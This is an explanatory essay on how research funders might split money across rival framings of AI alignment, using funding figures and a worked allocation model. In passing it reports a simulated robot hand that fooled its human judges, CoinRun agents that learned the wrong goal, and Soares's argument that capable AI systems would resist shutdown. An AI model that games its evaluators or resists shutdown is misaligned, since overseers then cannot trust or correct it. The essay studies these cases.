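# Portfolio and hedging arguments for funding rival framings of AI alignment

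## Alignment framings and the money that funds them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern AI model's goals into its code. They train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on some measure, then infer its goals from its behaviour, and that inference can be wrong. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a 2025 appeal from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, described the danger as systems that end up with goals nobody gave them and harm people in pursuing them.

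Researchers roughly agree on that much, but they disagree about which part of the problem is hard, which parts will resolve themselves, and what a solution would look like. In most sciences, such disputes end when one side's methods visibly work. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has explained that alignment may be an exception because companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so failure may not force a resolution until very late.

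Research funders have to choose before then. A foundation can put its whole budget behind the account of the problem it finds most convincing, or it can hedge by also funding work based on accounts it thinks less likely. Portfolio and hedging arguments are about how much to hedge.

### Framings and the agendas that follow from them

A framing is a way of dividing the alignment problem into subproblems, together with the assumptions that justify the division. Funders pay for agendas, which are research programmes that follow from a framing. Much of the doubt is about whether the framings are right. A team can carry out its agenda perfectly and still contribute nothing if its framing is mistaken.

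One framing treats alignment as the problem of specifying a good objective. A simulated robot hand illustrates the standard failure. Researchers trained it to grab a ball by rewarding it when human judges, watching through a camera, approved of the result. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have a grip, and it was rewarded for that appearance. Research agendas based on this framing try to give the system a better target. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of attempts and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers used this method in 2017 to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. In debate, two AI systems argue before human judges, so each has a reason to expose the other's tricks. Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, works on assistance games,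 in which the machine starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence.

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, illustrates the opposite case. In 2021, a team studied agents that were rewarded for reaching a coin, which was what the developers wanted them to do. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran to the far end. The reward was correct, so specifying it more carefully would not have helped. This result supports the framing that the hard part of alignment is getting a system to learn the objective, however well its developers have specified it. Researchers call this problem inner alignment, and they call the problem of specifying the objective outer alignment. A funder who holds this view will pay for tests that put models in situations unlike their training, and for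 interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. The CoinRun team tried interpretability tools on its agent to see whether they could reveal the mistaken goal.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, divides the problem differently. He wrote in 2022 that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything at all looked harder to him than working out where to aim it. His test case, taken from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI asked to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires great ability, producing strawberries rather than something else shows that the developers can direct that ability, and stopping shows that the AI accepts limits. The task involves little moral philosophy. This view calls for basic research into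 how a general intelligence comes to have goals and how anyone could set them.

Other researchers begin with the question of whom the AI should serve. They argue that an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly might be a catastrophe for everybody else, and that better methods for directing it would only make it more effective at causing harm. They would rather fund work on how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, and on who gets to decide. Soares does not dismiss the question, but he would postpone it. He would first direct very powerful systems at limited tasks that end the immediate danger, and leave the rest to some process that can reliably work out what people value.

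Researchers also disagree about method. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offered researchers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for experiments on models whose weights anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). One suggested project is to test whether further training can make a model better at defending computers while barely improving it at attacking them. Such work is useful if lessons from present models carry over to much stronger ones. People who want theory first doubt that they will, or think that experimenters do not yet know what to measure. Their agendas need mathematicians more than computing power. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recently approved $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI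 and Biosecurity*.

These divisions cut across one another. Soares wants deep understanding before anyone builds the dangerous systems, which sounds like a theory-first position, yet he calls the search for provable safety guarantees silly. So a funder listing the framings has to decide how finely to divide them, and two people under the same heading may not want each other's work funded.

### One result, opposite verdicts

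Soares illustrates his view with a story about a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations and succeeds at everything it tries. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in plain English. They practice accepting shutdown by letting certain characters remove them from a game, and they practice restraint by learning not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They answer moral questions as accurately as any other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy after all.

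If the alignment problem is to specify good objectives and check the results on current models, the staff's conclusion is justified, at least in large part. Each success is measurable and relates to something people feared.

Then, in the story, the systems become competent far outside the conditions of their training, which Soares calls the sharp left turn, but their good behaviour does not carry over. He argues that abilities carry over to new domains because accurate thinking is useful everywhere, so many different kinds of training produce it. No comparable force pushes a system's goals towards the ones its operators prefer. Worse, a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, which works against the shutdown training. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites for food and sex because those appetites led to offspring.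 Once humans were clever enough to understand the connection, they kept the appetites but invented condoms so that they could have sex without having children.

OpenMind's results are close to irrelevant for Soares. He said in advance, in a footnote, that good answers to moral questions would not be much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. He also conceded that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects is already in. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might seeing AI systems pass certain levels of ability with no left turn, though he could not say beforehand which levels. His critics answer that larger organisations will have somewhat weaker systems first, and that these systems will keep any single AI from taking control of the future. They add that natural selection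 is a poor guide to what intelligent developers can do.

Both sides of the argument expect OpenMind to have early successes, so a funder cannot use those successes to tell which side is right.

People also disagree about the value of existing research. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer neural networks piece by piece, and people in the field have often considered it useful under nearly any account of the danger. In a May 2026 post in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised researchers whose ambitious safety projects had not succeeded. Buck Shlegeris, of the safety laboratory Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people who worked on it could have done instead. His argument compares the value of the findings with that of other work, without needing to dispute the findings themselves,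 and the comparison depends on what one thinks the problem is.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs, than any other philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It has also begun to make very large single grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, presumably because it includes policy work. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice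 nonprofit, gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

The other philanthropic funders are smaller, and their priorities vary. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors but also runs its own funds. One of these, the *Frontier AI Fund*, raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI.

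The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the company OpenAI, could outspend every other funder. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba expected it to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and $25 billion in the longer run on medical research and what he calls AI resilience. He wrote that the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, but that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only one of several things needed, alongside public infrastructure and coordination within the industry. The budget reflects this change of framing. Resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety, and under model safety the OpenAI Foundation lists independent testing and industry standards alongside foundational research.

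| Funder | Amount | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m in 2025; over $1bn expected in 2026 | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60m in 2025; about $177m in the first half of 2026, going by the rise in its published total | AI risk in general, including donors' money that Longview directs |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100m planned for 2026 | May include causes other than AI |
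| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30m to $40m a year recently | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130m in its first few months of AI resilience grants | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |

Adding up the column would give a misleading total, because some funders pass money through others and only part of each sum pays for alignment research in the narrow sense.

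Governments and AI companies give outside researchers much less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created The Alignment Project to fund independent research, and Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI added $7.5 million to it in February 2026. OpenAI said that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the big laboratories, and that its contribution helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. These pools are small if $7.5 million can make such a difference. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, to which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contribute, totals somewhat over $10 million. The companies also pay for their own safety teams. A rough estimate for 2023, surely out of date now, put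 the cost at $32 million a year across four companies.

Funding on this scale is new. 80,000 Hours reports that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Toby Ord estimated that spending on AI risk in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, already the largest funder, spent about $73 million, and its successor now expects to commit more than ten times that amount in a year. More may follow, since all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune, 2026). *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that the amount will depend on what the AI companies are worth.

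Philanthropic funding for AI safety remains small next to spending on AI itself. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). 80,000 Hours' best guess is that philanthropists had given AI safety less than $5 billion in total by the middle of 2026, which is under 8% of that round.

AI safety funders are shorter of grantmakers than of money. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world do this job. If together they direct $1 billion a year, each has to place an average of $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, told prospective applicants that when the foundation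 hires one fewer grantmaker, tens of millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. This shortage can make hedging harder, because to fund an unfamiliar framing well, a foundation needs someone who can tell good work within it from bad, and it may not have such a person to spare.

### An invented example with three framings

Grantmakers seldom make these calculations explicitly. According to 80,000 Hours, they usually decide on AI safety grants using some combination of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. But hedging arguments are hard to compare without numbers, and a few definitions make it possible to calculate them.

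A funder's credence in a framing is the probability they assign to its being the right one. An agenda's returns curve shows how its chance of success, if its framing is right, depends on the money spent on it. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.4 in a framing and thinks a grant would give the matching agenda a 50% chance of success if that framing is right. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the grant's expected value is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Hedging means funding framings other than the one in which the funder has the highest credence.

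Now imagine a funder with $30 million, about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away in a year, and three framings called A, B and C. Everything in the example is invented. Exactly one of the framings is right, and the funder's credences are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Money spent on a wrong framing achieves nothing. If the funder spends x million dollars on the right one, the chance of success is

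1 − e^(−x/20)

where e is the constant 2.718… The curve rises steeply and then flattens. Spending $10 million on the right framing gives a 39% chance of success, $20 million gives 63%, and the full $30 million gives 78%. The first $10 million therefore adds 39 percentage points, while the last $10 million adds fewer than 15. No sum buys certainty.

Real research is messier in ways that matter. Two framings might both be partly right, or all three might be wrong. An agenda might produce nothing at all until it can pay for a full team. The example also has no deadline and no other funders, and it treats money as the only thing in short supply. What it does have is a definite question. If the funder spends a, b and c million dollars on the three framings, with a + b + c = 30, the overall chance of success is

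0.5 × (1 − e^(−a/20)) + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−b/20)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−c/20))

and the funder has to choose a, b and c.

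## Fund the best expected return and spread only as returns diminish

The simplest way to choose a, b and c is to take the split with the highest overall chance of success. A funder who does this is risk-neutral, ranking options by expected value alone and giving no extra credit for safety. For a small donor, this usually means putting everything on the most promising option. The funder with $30 million should spread the money because of diminishing returns, not caution.

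### The appeal to finance

Investors spread their money to avoid wide swings in what they earn. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, expressed this mathematically. He began with an investor who wants only the highest expected return. A portfolio's expected return is the average of the expected returns on its holdings, weighted by the money in each, so it can never exceed the highest of them. This investor therefore does at least as well by putting everything into the security with the highest expected return. Markowitz thought diversification was obviously sensible, so he rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone and assumed that the investor also dislikes variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Such an investor will give up some expected return to reduce variance.

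Two AI safety researchers applied this reasoning to their own field in 2022. They argued that an individual may do best to specialise in the approach with the highest expected value, but that a whole field should not rely on one approach, because the field fails if that approach does. Their example was the large share of early safety work that went into reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. Few safety researchers then worked on the rest of deep learning, which later looked at least as promising.

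An interpretability researcher replied that the analogy was mistaken. Investors will pay to reduce variance, but people working on AI safety want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so they should look only at how much each extra person lowers the expected risk. The researcher thought returns probably increase at first, since research is hard for someone entirely alone in a field, and diminish later, though it was unclear when that would start in a field so much smaller than machine learning as a whole. And if alignment work helps only once it is fully mature, backing the likeliest path alone could be right. The researcher still leaned towards a diverse portfolio, mainly because the field would learn more from one.

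The critic is right about variance, as the three-framing example shows. A plan with success chance P has variance P × (1 − P), so funding nothing, which is certain to fail, has zero variance. Putting all $30 million on A gives a success chance of 0.388 and a variance of 0.238. The best split, worked out below, raises these to 0.435 and 0.246, so the better plan is also riskier by Markowitz's measure.

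A field with three bets can still fail, just as a field with one bet fails if that bet does. In the example, the funder who spreads $30 million in the best possible way still fails more than half the time. Spreading is worth doing only if it makes failure less likely, and that depends on the returns curves.

Markowitz noted in a footnote that his result about the single best security assumes that expected returns do not depend on what the investor holds. This is reasonable for someone buying a few shares in a large company, but not for someone who provides most of an agenda's money, because the first $10 million changes what the next $10 million can do. Such a funder can therefore care only about expected value and still want to spread money across agendas.

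Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, concluded that even a society with no aversion to risk should generally run several projects on the same problem. In their model, society uses only the best result, so a second team adds nothing by repeating the first team's discovery but a great deal by succeeding where the first fails. They made an exception for cases where increasing returns are strong enough to make a single project the best choice. The funder choosing among A, B and C faces a situation they said sometimes arises in basic research, where only one approach is right and nobody knows beforehand which it is.

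### Equal marginal value

To find the best split, the funder has to know what the next dollar would do in each place. A framing with credence p that receives x million dollars contributes p × (1 − e^(−x/20)) to the overall chance of success. Its marginal value, the rate at which this contribution grows as x grows, is

(p/20) × e^(−x/20)

Before any funding, x is zero and the marginal value is p/20, so the first million adds roughly 2.5 percentage points if spent on A, 1.5 on B or 1 on C.

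If another dollar would do more good in B than the last dollar does in A, the funder's split is not the best one, because moving a dollar from A to B would raise the overall chance of success. The same argument applies to any pair of framings. So in the best split, the last dollar does the same amount of good in every framing that receives money, and a first dollar would do no more good than that in any framing that receives none.

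When every agenda's returns diminish from the start, as they do here, any split that passes this test is the best one. But if an agenda needs a minimum sum before it produces much, a split can pass the test and still be a poor choice.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this rule long before AI safety was a field, in a passage now online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004). A researcher should begin with the study that offers the highest return and continue until its return falls to what starting another would offer. The researcher then carries both forward at equal rates of return until a third is worth starting. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, traces the idea to an 1879 note in which Peirce set out an economic model for choosing research projects. Wible thinks there is a case for calling it the first piece of modern scientific research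 in economics.

### Solving the example

Peirce's procedure solves the three-framing example in a few steps. The funder starts with A, because its first dollar is worth the most. As money goes in, A's marginal value falls, and it reaches the value of B's first dollar when

0.5 × e^(−a/20) = 0.3

The division by 20 appears on both sides and cancels. Taking natural logarithms gives a = 20 × ln(0.5/0.3), or about 10.2, so the first $10.2 million should all go to A. A funder with $10 million should therefore not hedge, and their chance of success is 0.197. Dividing the money in proportion to the credences, with $5 million for A, $3 million for B and $2 million for C, would lower that chance to 0.171.

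Beyond $10.2 million, A and B each get half of every further dollar, because their curves have the same shape and only an equal split keeps their marginal values equal. C starts to receive money once both marginal values have fallen to 0.2, the value of C's first dollar. A reaches that point at about $18.3 million (0.5 × e^(−a/20) = 0.2) and B at about $8.1 million (0.3 × e^(−b/20) = 0.2). A funder with less than the combined $26.4 million therefore gives C nothing, despite thinking it has a one in five chance of being right.

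The $30 million funder has about $3.6 million left at this point and divides it equally, which adds $1.2 million to each framing. The final split is $19.5 million for A, $9.3 million for B and $1.2 million for C. The overall chance of success is

0.5 × 0.623 + 0.3 × 0.372 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 0.435

A funder with $100 million follows the same steps and has $73.6 million to divide equally after C enters.

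| Budget | To A | To B | To C | Chance of success, best split | Chance of success, all on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $10m | 0 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| $30m | $19.5m | $9.3m | $1.2m | 0.435 | 0.388 |
| $100m | $42.8m | $32.6m | $24.5m | 0.824 | 0.497 |

(Rounding leaves the last row slightly short of $100 million.)

All three funders have the same credences and indifference to risk, yet hedging adds nothing to one funder's chance of success and almost 33 percentage points to another's. At $30 million the gain is under 5 points, but a funder who backed only A would need $40.7 million to do as well. A has a 50% chance of being wrong, so backing A alone can never give a better chance than 0.5, which the best split reaches with $37.4 million. Above that budget, no amount of money spent on A alone can match the best split.

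The funder's budget shares also differ from their credences. C gets 4% of a $30 million budget and almost a quarter of a $100 million one. An outsider who inferred the funder's beliefs from their grants would be wrong in both cases.

### What counts as a large budget

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied the same problem with scientists instead of dollars. He imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build toy models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it. But in his story only the toy models could have given the answer, so the chemists are "still working on the problem."

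His returns curve has the same form as the one in the example. With n workers, a method succeeds with probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. He assumed for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. If N workers are available, the best number to put on the favourite is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

provided that ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. Otherwise everyone should work on the favourite. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 1/20, the condition requires N to be more than 10.2, which is the point where B enters the example.

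Kitcher's condition depends on k as well as N, so whether a budget is large or small depends on what the research costs. If progress on every framing were five times as expensive, k would be 1/100. B would then receive money only once the budget passed about $51 million, and the funder with $30 million would be right to put it all on A. Nobody knows k for an alignment agenda, so a funder who says that their budget is big enough to justify hedging is relying on a guess about it.

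The best split also depends on the shape of the returns curve. Cotton-Barratt, in work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that research on a collection of problems gives approximately logarithmic returns over a central range, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. The marginal value of money is then proportional to p/x, and the funder equalizes marginal values by spending in proportion to credence. The $30 million would go $15 million to A, $9 million to B and $6 million to C. C would get five times what it got under the original curve, even though the funder's credence in it hasn't changed. Logarithmic returns also make the first dollars so valuable that every framing gets something, however small the budget. That can't be true for very small sums, and Cotton-Barratt's argument covers only the middle of the range.

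The advocates of a diverse portfolio also had a better argument than the one from finance. They held that AI safety depends on many factors that multiply together, so ignoring one amounts to setting it to zero. Suppose a funder needs both a technical method and a laboratory willing to use it, and each succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x/20), where x is the amount spent on it in millions of dollars. Spending $15 million on each gives 0.528 × 0.528, or about 0.28, while spending all $30 million on one gives zero. A risk-neutral funder would spread here. But the argument applies to things that are needed together, and rival framings are alternatives. If A is right, success did not depend on the money spent on B. Peirce treated the two cases separately. When one kind of knowledge can replace another, he expected less investigation of each but more in total. When they are useful only in combination,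 he thought it worth continuing until the least profitable of them yields almost nothing.

### Small donors

Most people who give to charity are in the position of the $10 million funder, or give far less. Econlib (2008) reports a 1997 result by the economist Steven Landsburg that, under weak assumptions, a rational altruist gives to only one charity. An ordinary donation is too small to turn the world's most important cause into the second most important. The exception is a donor who is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous.

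*On not diversifying charity* gives the mathematical reason that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance. In its example, a $10,000 donation to A lowers A's marginal value by about 0.05%, but that value would have to fall by 40% before B became the better choice. A donor this small should give everything to the charity with the highest marginal value.

Foundations such as Coefficient Giving are not small in this sense, since a single agenda may employ only a few dozen people. Tomasik's *When should altruists be financially risk averse*, published by Reducing Suffering, advises donors to large charities that can easily expand to be roughly risk-neutral and not diversify, and gives the opposite advice for small start-ups. Tomasik points out that a start-up given millions of dollars on its first day would need a long time to use them well. Alignment agendas mostly resemble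 the start-ups, so a large funder will meet diminishing returns early. Most of Tomasik's advice follows from applying risk neutrality to diminishing returns.

### When a philanthropist could be risk-averse

One common defence of caution counts diminishing returns twice. If the tenth million does less good than the first, a funder has reason to be risk-averse about money. But the returns curve already reflects this, so a funder who has used the curve to calculate the chance of success should not apply a further discount for risk on the same grounds.

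In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) defends a kind of caution that the curve does not reflect. She thinks a rational person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In her theory, a person values a gamble by starting with the worst possible outcome, which is the guaranteed minimum, and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability. A risk-neutral person weights each improvement by the probability itself, while a cautious person uses something smaller, such as its square.

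Her central case is a donor with $200 and two charities, exactly one of which is effective. Each is equally likely to be the effective one. Every $100 does two units of good at the effective charity and one at the other. Giving everything to one charity produces either two units or four, and giving $100 to each produces three for certain. The average is three either way, so a risk-neutral donor is indifferent. A cautious donor who squares probabilities values giving everything to one charity at only 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5, and so prefers to hedge by dividing the money, as an investor might, even though returns don't diminish.

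Buchak's theory, however, does not change which plan is best in the three-framing example. The only outcomes are success, worth 1, and failure, worth 0, so a plan's value is the weighting function applied to its chance of success. As long as that function rises with probability, the plan with the highest chance of success has the highest value. A very cautious funder and a risk-neutral one therefore both choose $19.5 million, $9.3 million and $1.2 million.

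Caution can change the split only if some outcomes fall between a good future and a lost one, and the framings differ on whether any do. Someone who expects Soares's sharp left turn sees only those two outcomes. Buchak's argument has force for someone who expects AI to cause many separate harms, some of which research will prevent, because they see a long range of outcomes. They might reasonably accept a slightly lower average return to make sure of preventing some of the harm.

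Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies to Buchak that this kind of caution is out of place in choices made for other people. People may trade some of their own expected welfare for security, but Snowden thinks a donor should maximise the expected welfare of others, which in simple cases means giving to one charity. He accepts that more complicated cases can give other reasons for funding several. Buchak leaves open whether a gift should follow the donor's attitude to risk, the attitude of the people the donor wants to help, or a single correct attitude for everybody. Snowden's position is attractive for a foundation, because its staff have no obvious right to give up other people's expected welfare for their own peace of mind. It is weaker if the people at risk would themselves choose the cautious option, as many probably would when the risk is a catastrophe.

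Buchak explains that even a donor who accepts her theory should sometimes give everything to one charity. One charity may protect against a danger that already exists, in which case a cautious donor gives it everything. Or the future may already be so uncertain that the option with the higher expected value also gives a better chance of reaching any given level of good, so a cautious donor would choose it too. And if everyone else has given to one charity, a cautious donor may give only to the other, to balance the total. Much depends on whether donors consider their money separately or as part of what all donors give. The world's uncertainty is far larger than the effect of one person's gift, but not necessarily larger than the effect of a field's combined spending.

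Buchak's theory has a larger effect on the choice between causes. She compares three programmes with equal expected value. The first almost certainly brings a small benefit, the second makes a disaster slightly less likely, and the third makes a wonderful outcome slightly more likely. A risk-averse person prefers the second, because it improves the worst outcomes, and ranks the near-certain benefit next. So risk aversion can give a foundation comparing AI safety with bed nets a reason to spend more on AI safety, but it gives little guidance on how to divide that money among A, B and C.

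The risk-neutral method requires difficult judgements. To compare a dollar for A with a dollar for B, the funder must assign credences to both framings and measure success under each on the same scale. Soares and the staff of his fictional OpenMind would disagree about what the company's results were worth, and a funder who finds both views reasonable may have no common scale.

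## Divide the budget among worldviews

Open Philanthropy had no common scale for choosing between causes such as malaria, factory farming and AI, so it decided to give each of several worldviews a share of its money and to spend each share as someone with that worldview would. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, still follows this policy, which it calls worldview diversification. A funder could treat alignment framings the same way, although several of the reasons for the policy apply to them only weakly.

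### Why the foundation backs several worldviews

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These include beliefs about facts, morality and method, including how to handle uncertainty.

His clearest example was chickens. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against battery cages did the equivalent of adding a year to a hen's life for one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years are equally valuable, and none if hens don't matter. Very few views in between make the two causes about equally good, so a funder who weights each view's estimate by its probability will almost always give everything to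 one side. In *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, Tadepalli quotes Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calling this process "really chaotic".

Karnofsky conceded that there is a good case for accepting that result. A foundation that does no good faces nothing like bankruptcy, so it can risk backing its best guess. He still favored spreading the money, for reasons of very different kinds.

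Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the current statement of the policy, puts most weight on the idea that some values have no common scale. In 2018 Open Philanthropy illustrated the difficulty with a calculation whose result depends on the unit chosen, even when the funder's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to a view on which a chicken's life is worth 1% of a human's and to a view on which it is worth nothing. If the unit is a human life, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a unit on average, and the cage campaigns beat the malaria charity fifty to one. If the unit is a chicken's life, a human is worth 100 units on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, and the malaria charity wins easily.

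Coefficient Giving accepts that this position is controversial in philosophy. In response, it divides the budget according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, knowing that the result will not be the best by any single standard.

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread the budget even if worldviews can be compared on a common scale. Karnofsky guessed that in causes like AI risk, once a funder is giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money does only about twice the good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one, and the whole budget does 10 there. Spreading the budget evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units. This is the same risk-neutral argument for spreading, and a funder who relies on it doesn't need separate buckets.

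Karnofsky's third argument is about fairness. He imagined people with different values agreeing on how to use money before they know who will have it. He thought they would want anyone who ended up with far more than the rest to support everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. If there were ten people and his guess about returns were right, the rich person's favourite cause would achieve half as much as it could have, but the nine other causes would each achieve that much too, instead of nothing.

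A similar agreement would appeal to people who disagree only about facts. Suppose each framing in the three-framing example has supporters who are certain of it, and that their chances of controlling the whole $30 million are 50% for A's supporters, 30% for B's and 20% for C's. If the winner takes everything, A's supporters see a 39% chance of success (a 50% chance of control times the 78% chance of success that $30 million would give them). If all three groups agree beforehand to fixed shares of $15 million, $9 million and $6 million, A's supporters see a 53% chance. B's supporters see their chance rise from 23% to 36%, and C's supporters see theirs rise from 16% to 26%. These gains give partisans a good reason to agree to fixed shares. The argument has less force for a single funder who gives some credence to all three framings, because that funder can look directly for the split with the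 highest overall chance of success.

Option value, the benefit of being able to change course later, carries over to alignment better. A foundation that already employs people who know a cause can expand quickly if its views change. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues informed enough to give feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns to more staff. An alignment funder who thinks C unlikely might still want someone who can tell good work on C from bad. That supports hiring a specialist and making a few grants, but perhaps not spending a fifth of the budget. The argument also assumes that useful evidence will arrive in time to act on, which Soares doubts.

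The remaining benefits are to the organisation. Working on several causes makes a foundation useful to more donors and more interesting to work for. It also makes a few visible successes more likely, and these help staff and outsiders judge whether the foundation's methods work. Karnofsky warned that his foundation's bets were few and shared some of their reasoning, which limits this last benefit. The benefit would be even smaller for a funder that bets only on alignment, because a second alignment agenda may take as long to show results as the first, while malaria grants show results sooner.

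### Setting the shares and spending them

In its 2018 plan, Open Philanthropy divided its capital into worldview buckets. It proposed starting from its credence in each worldview, roughly the probability that one would endorse it after extensive reflection, and then giving more to worldviews with more at stake. If the foundation had 80% credence in one worldview and 20% in another whose opportunities would be 1,000 times as good, the second would get more than 20% of the money, but not nearly all of it. The plan also allowed for agreements between buckets and for practical needs. Open Philanthropy expected to put at least half of its capital into improving the long-term future and about 10% into straightforward charity such as GiveWell's recommendations.

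Each bucket then had its own standard for grants. A grant to protect the long-term future had to be better than the last such grant the foundation would otherwise make, and nobody had to compare it with bed nets. This suited a foundation whose specialists each knew one field well. As a safeguard, the foundation should also take any chance to do an extraordinary amount of good by one worldview's standards while giving up only a modest, ordinary amount by another's. Open Philanthropy thought the first money in a new area might often qualify, because it pays for hiring staff and finding the very best grants.

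Coefficient Giving now has four worldviews, which centre on measurable gains in human health and wellbeing, scientific and technological progress, animals, and preventing global catastrophes. Every agenda based on A, B or C would fall under the last of these. The four worldviews therefore protect the AI budget from competition with work on malaria or chicken welfare, but they do not divide that budget among alignment framings.

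Within causes, Coefficient Giving thinks much as a risk-neutral funder would. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the foundation has tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, though some zero-sum choices between worldviews remain. The foundation's AI giving follows no single theory of how to make AI go well. Its technical safety team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants averaging under $800,000, which leaves room for many different approaches.

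Coefficient Giving's leaders differ on how much diversification adds once marginal returns are equal. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the foundation chose GiveWell mainly to bring the two organisations' funding bars closer together, since a gap between them would waste money. Berger saw a modest extra benefit in diversifying towards GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants, but his colleague Otis thought the comparison of funding bars already accounted for this benefit.

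### Are alignment framings worldviews?

Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan distinguishes two reasons for giving animals no weight. Some people think humans have special obligations to one another. Others might think animals are not conscious, which is a factual claim. The foundation found no evidence that could justify much confidence in that claim, and said it would handle this uncertainty with ordinary expected value.

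Most disputes between alignment framings are like the one about consciousness. Soares and the staff of his fictional OpenMind disagree about how trained systems develop, but they would recognise the same catastrophe if it happened. An unsure funder can give each side a credence and assign avoiding the catastrophe a value of 1, whichever framing turns out to be right.

The risk-neutral calculation also gives much less extreme results for alignment than for chickens. Because success counts as 1 under every framing, one framing can offer 10,000 times as much as another only if the funder thinks money would hardly help the second at all. In the three-framing example, expected value alone spreads $30 million over A, B and C, so it doesn't produce the all-or-nothing answer that buckets were meant to prevent.

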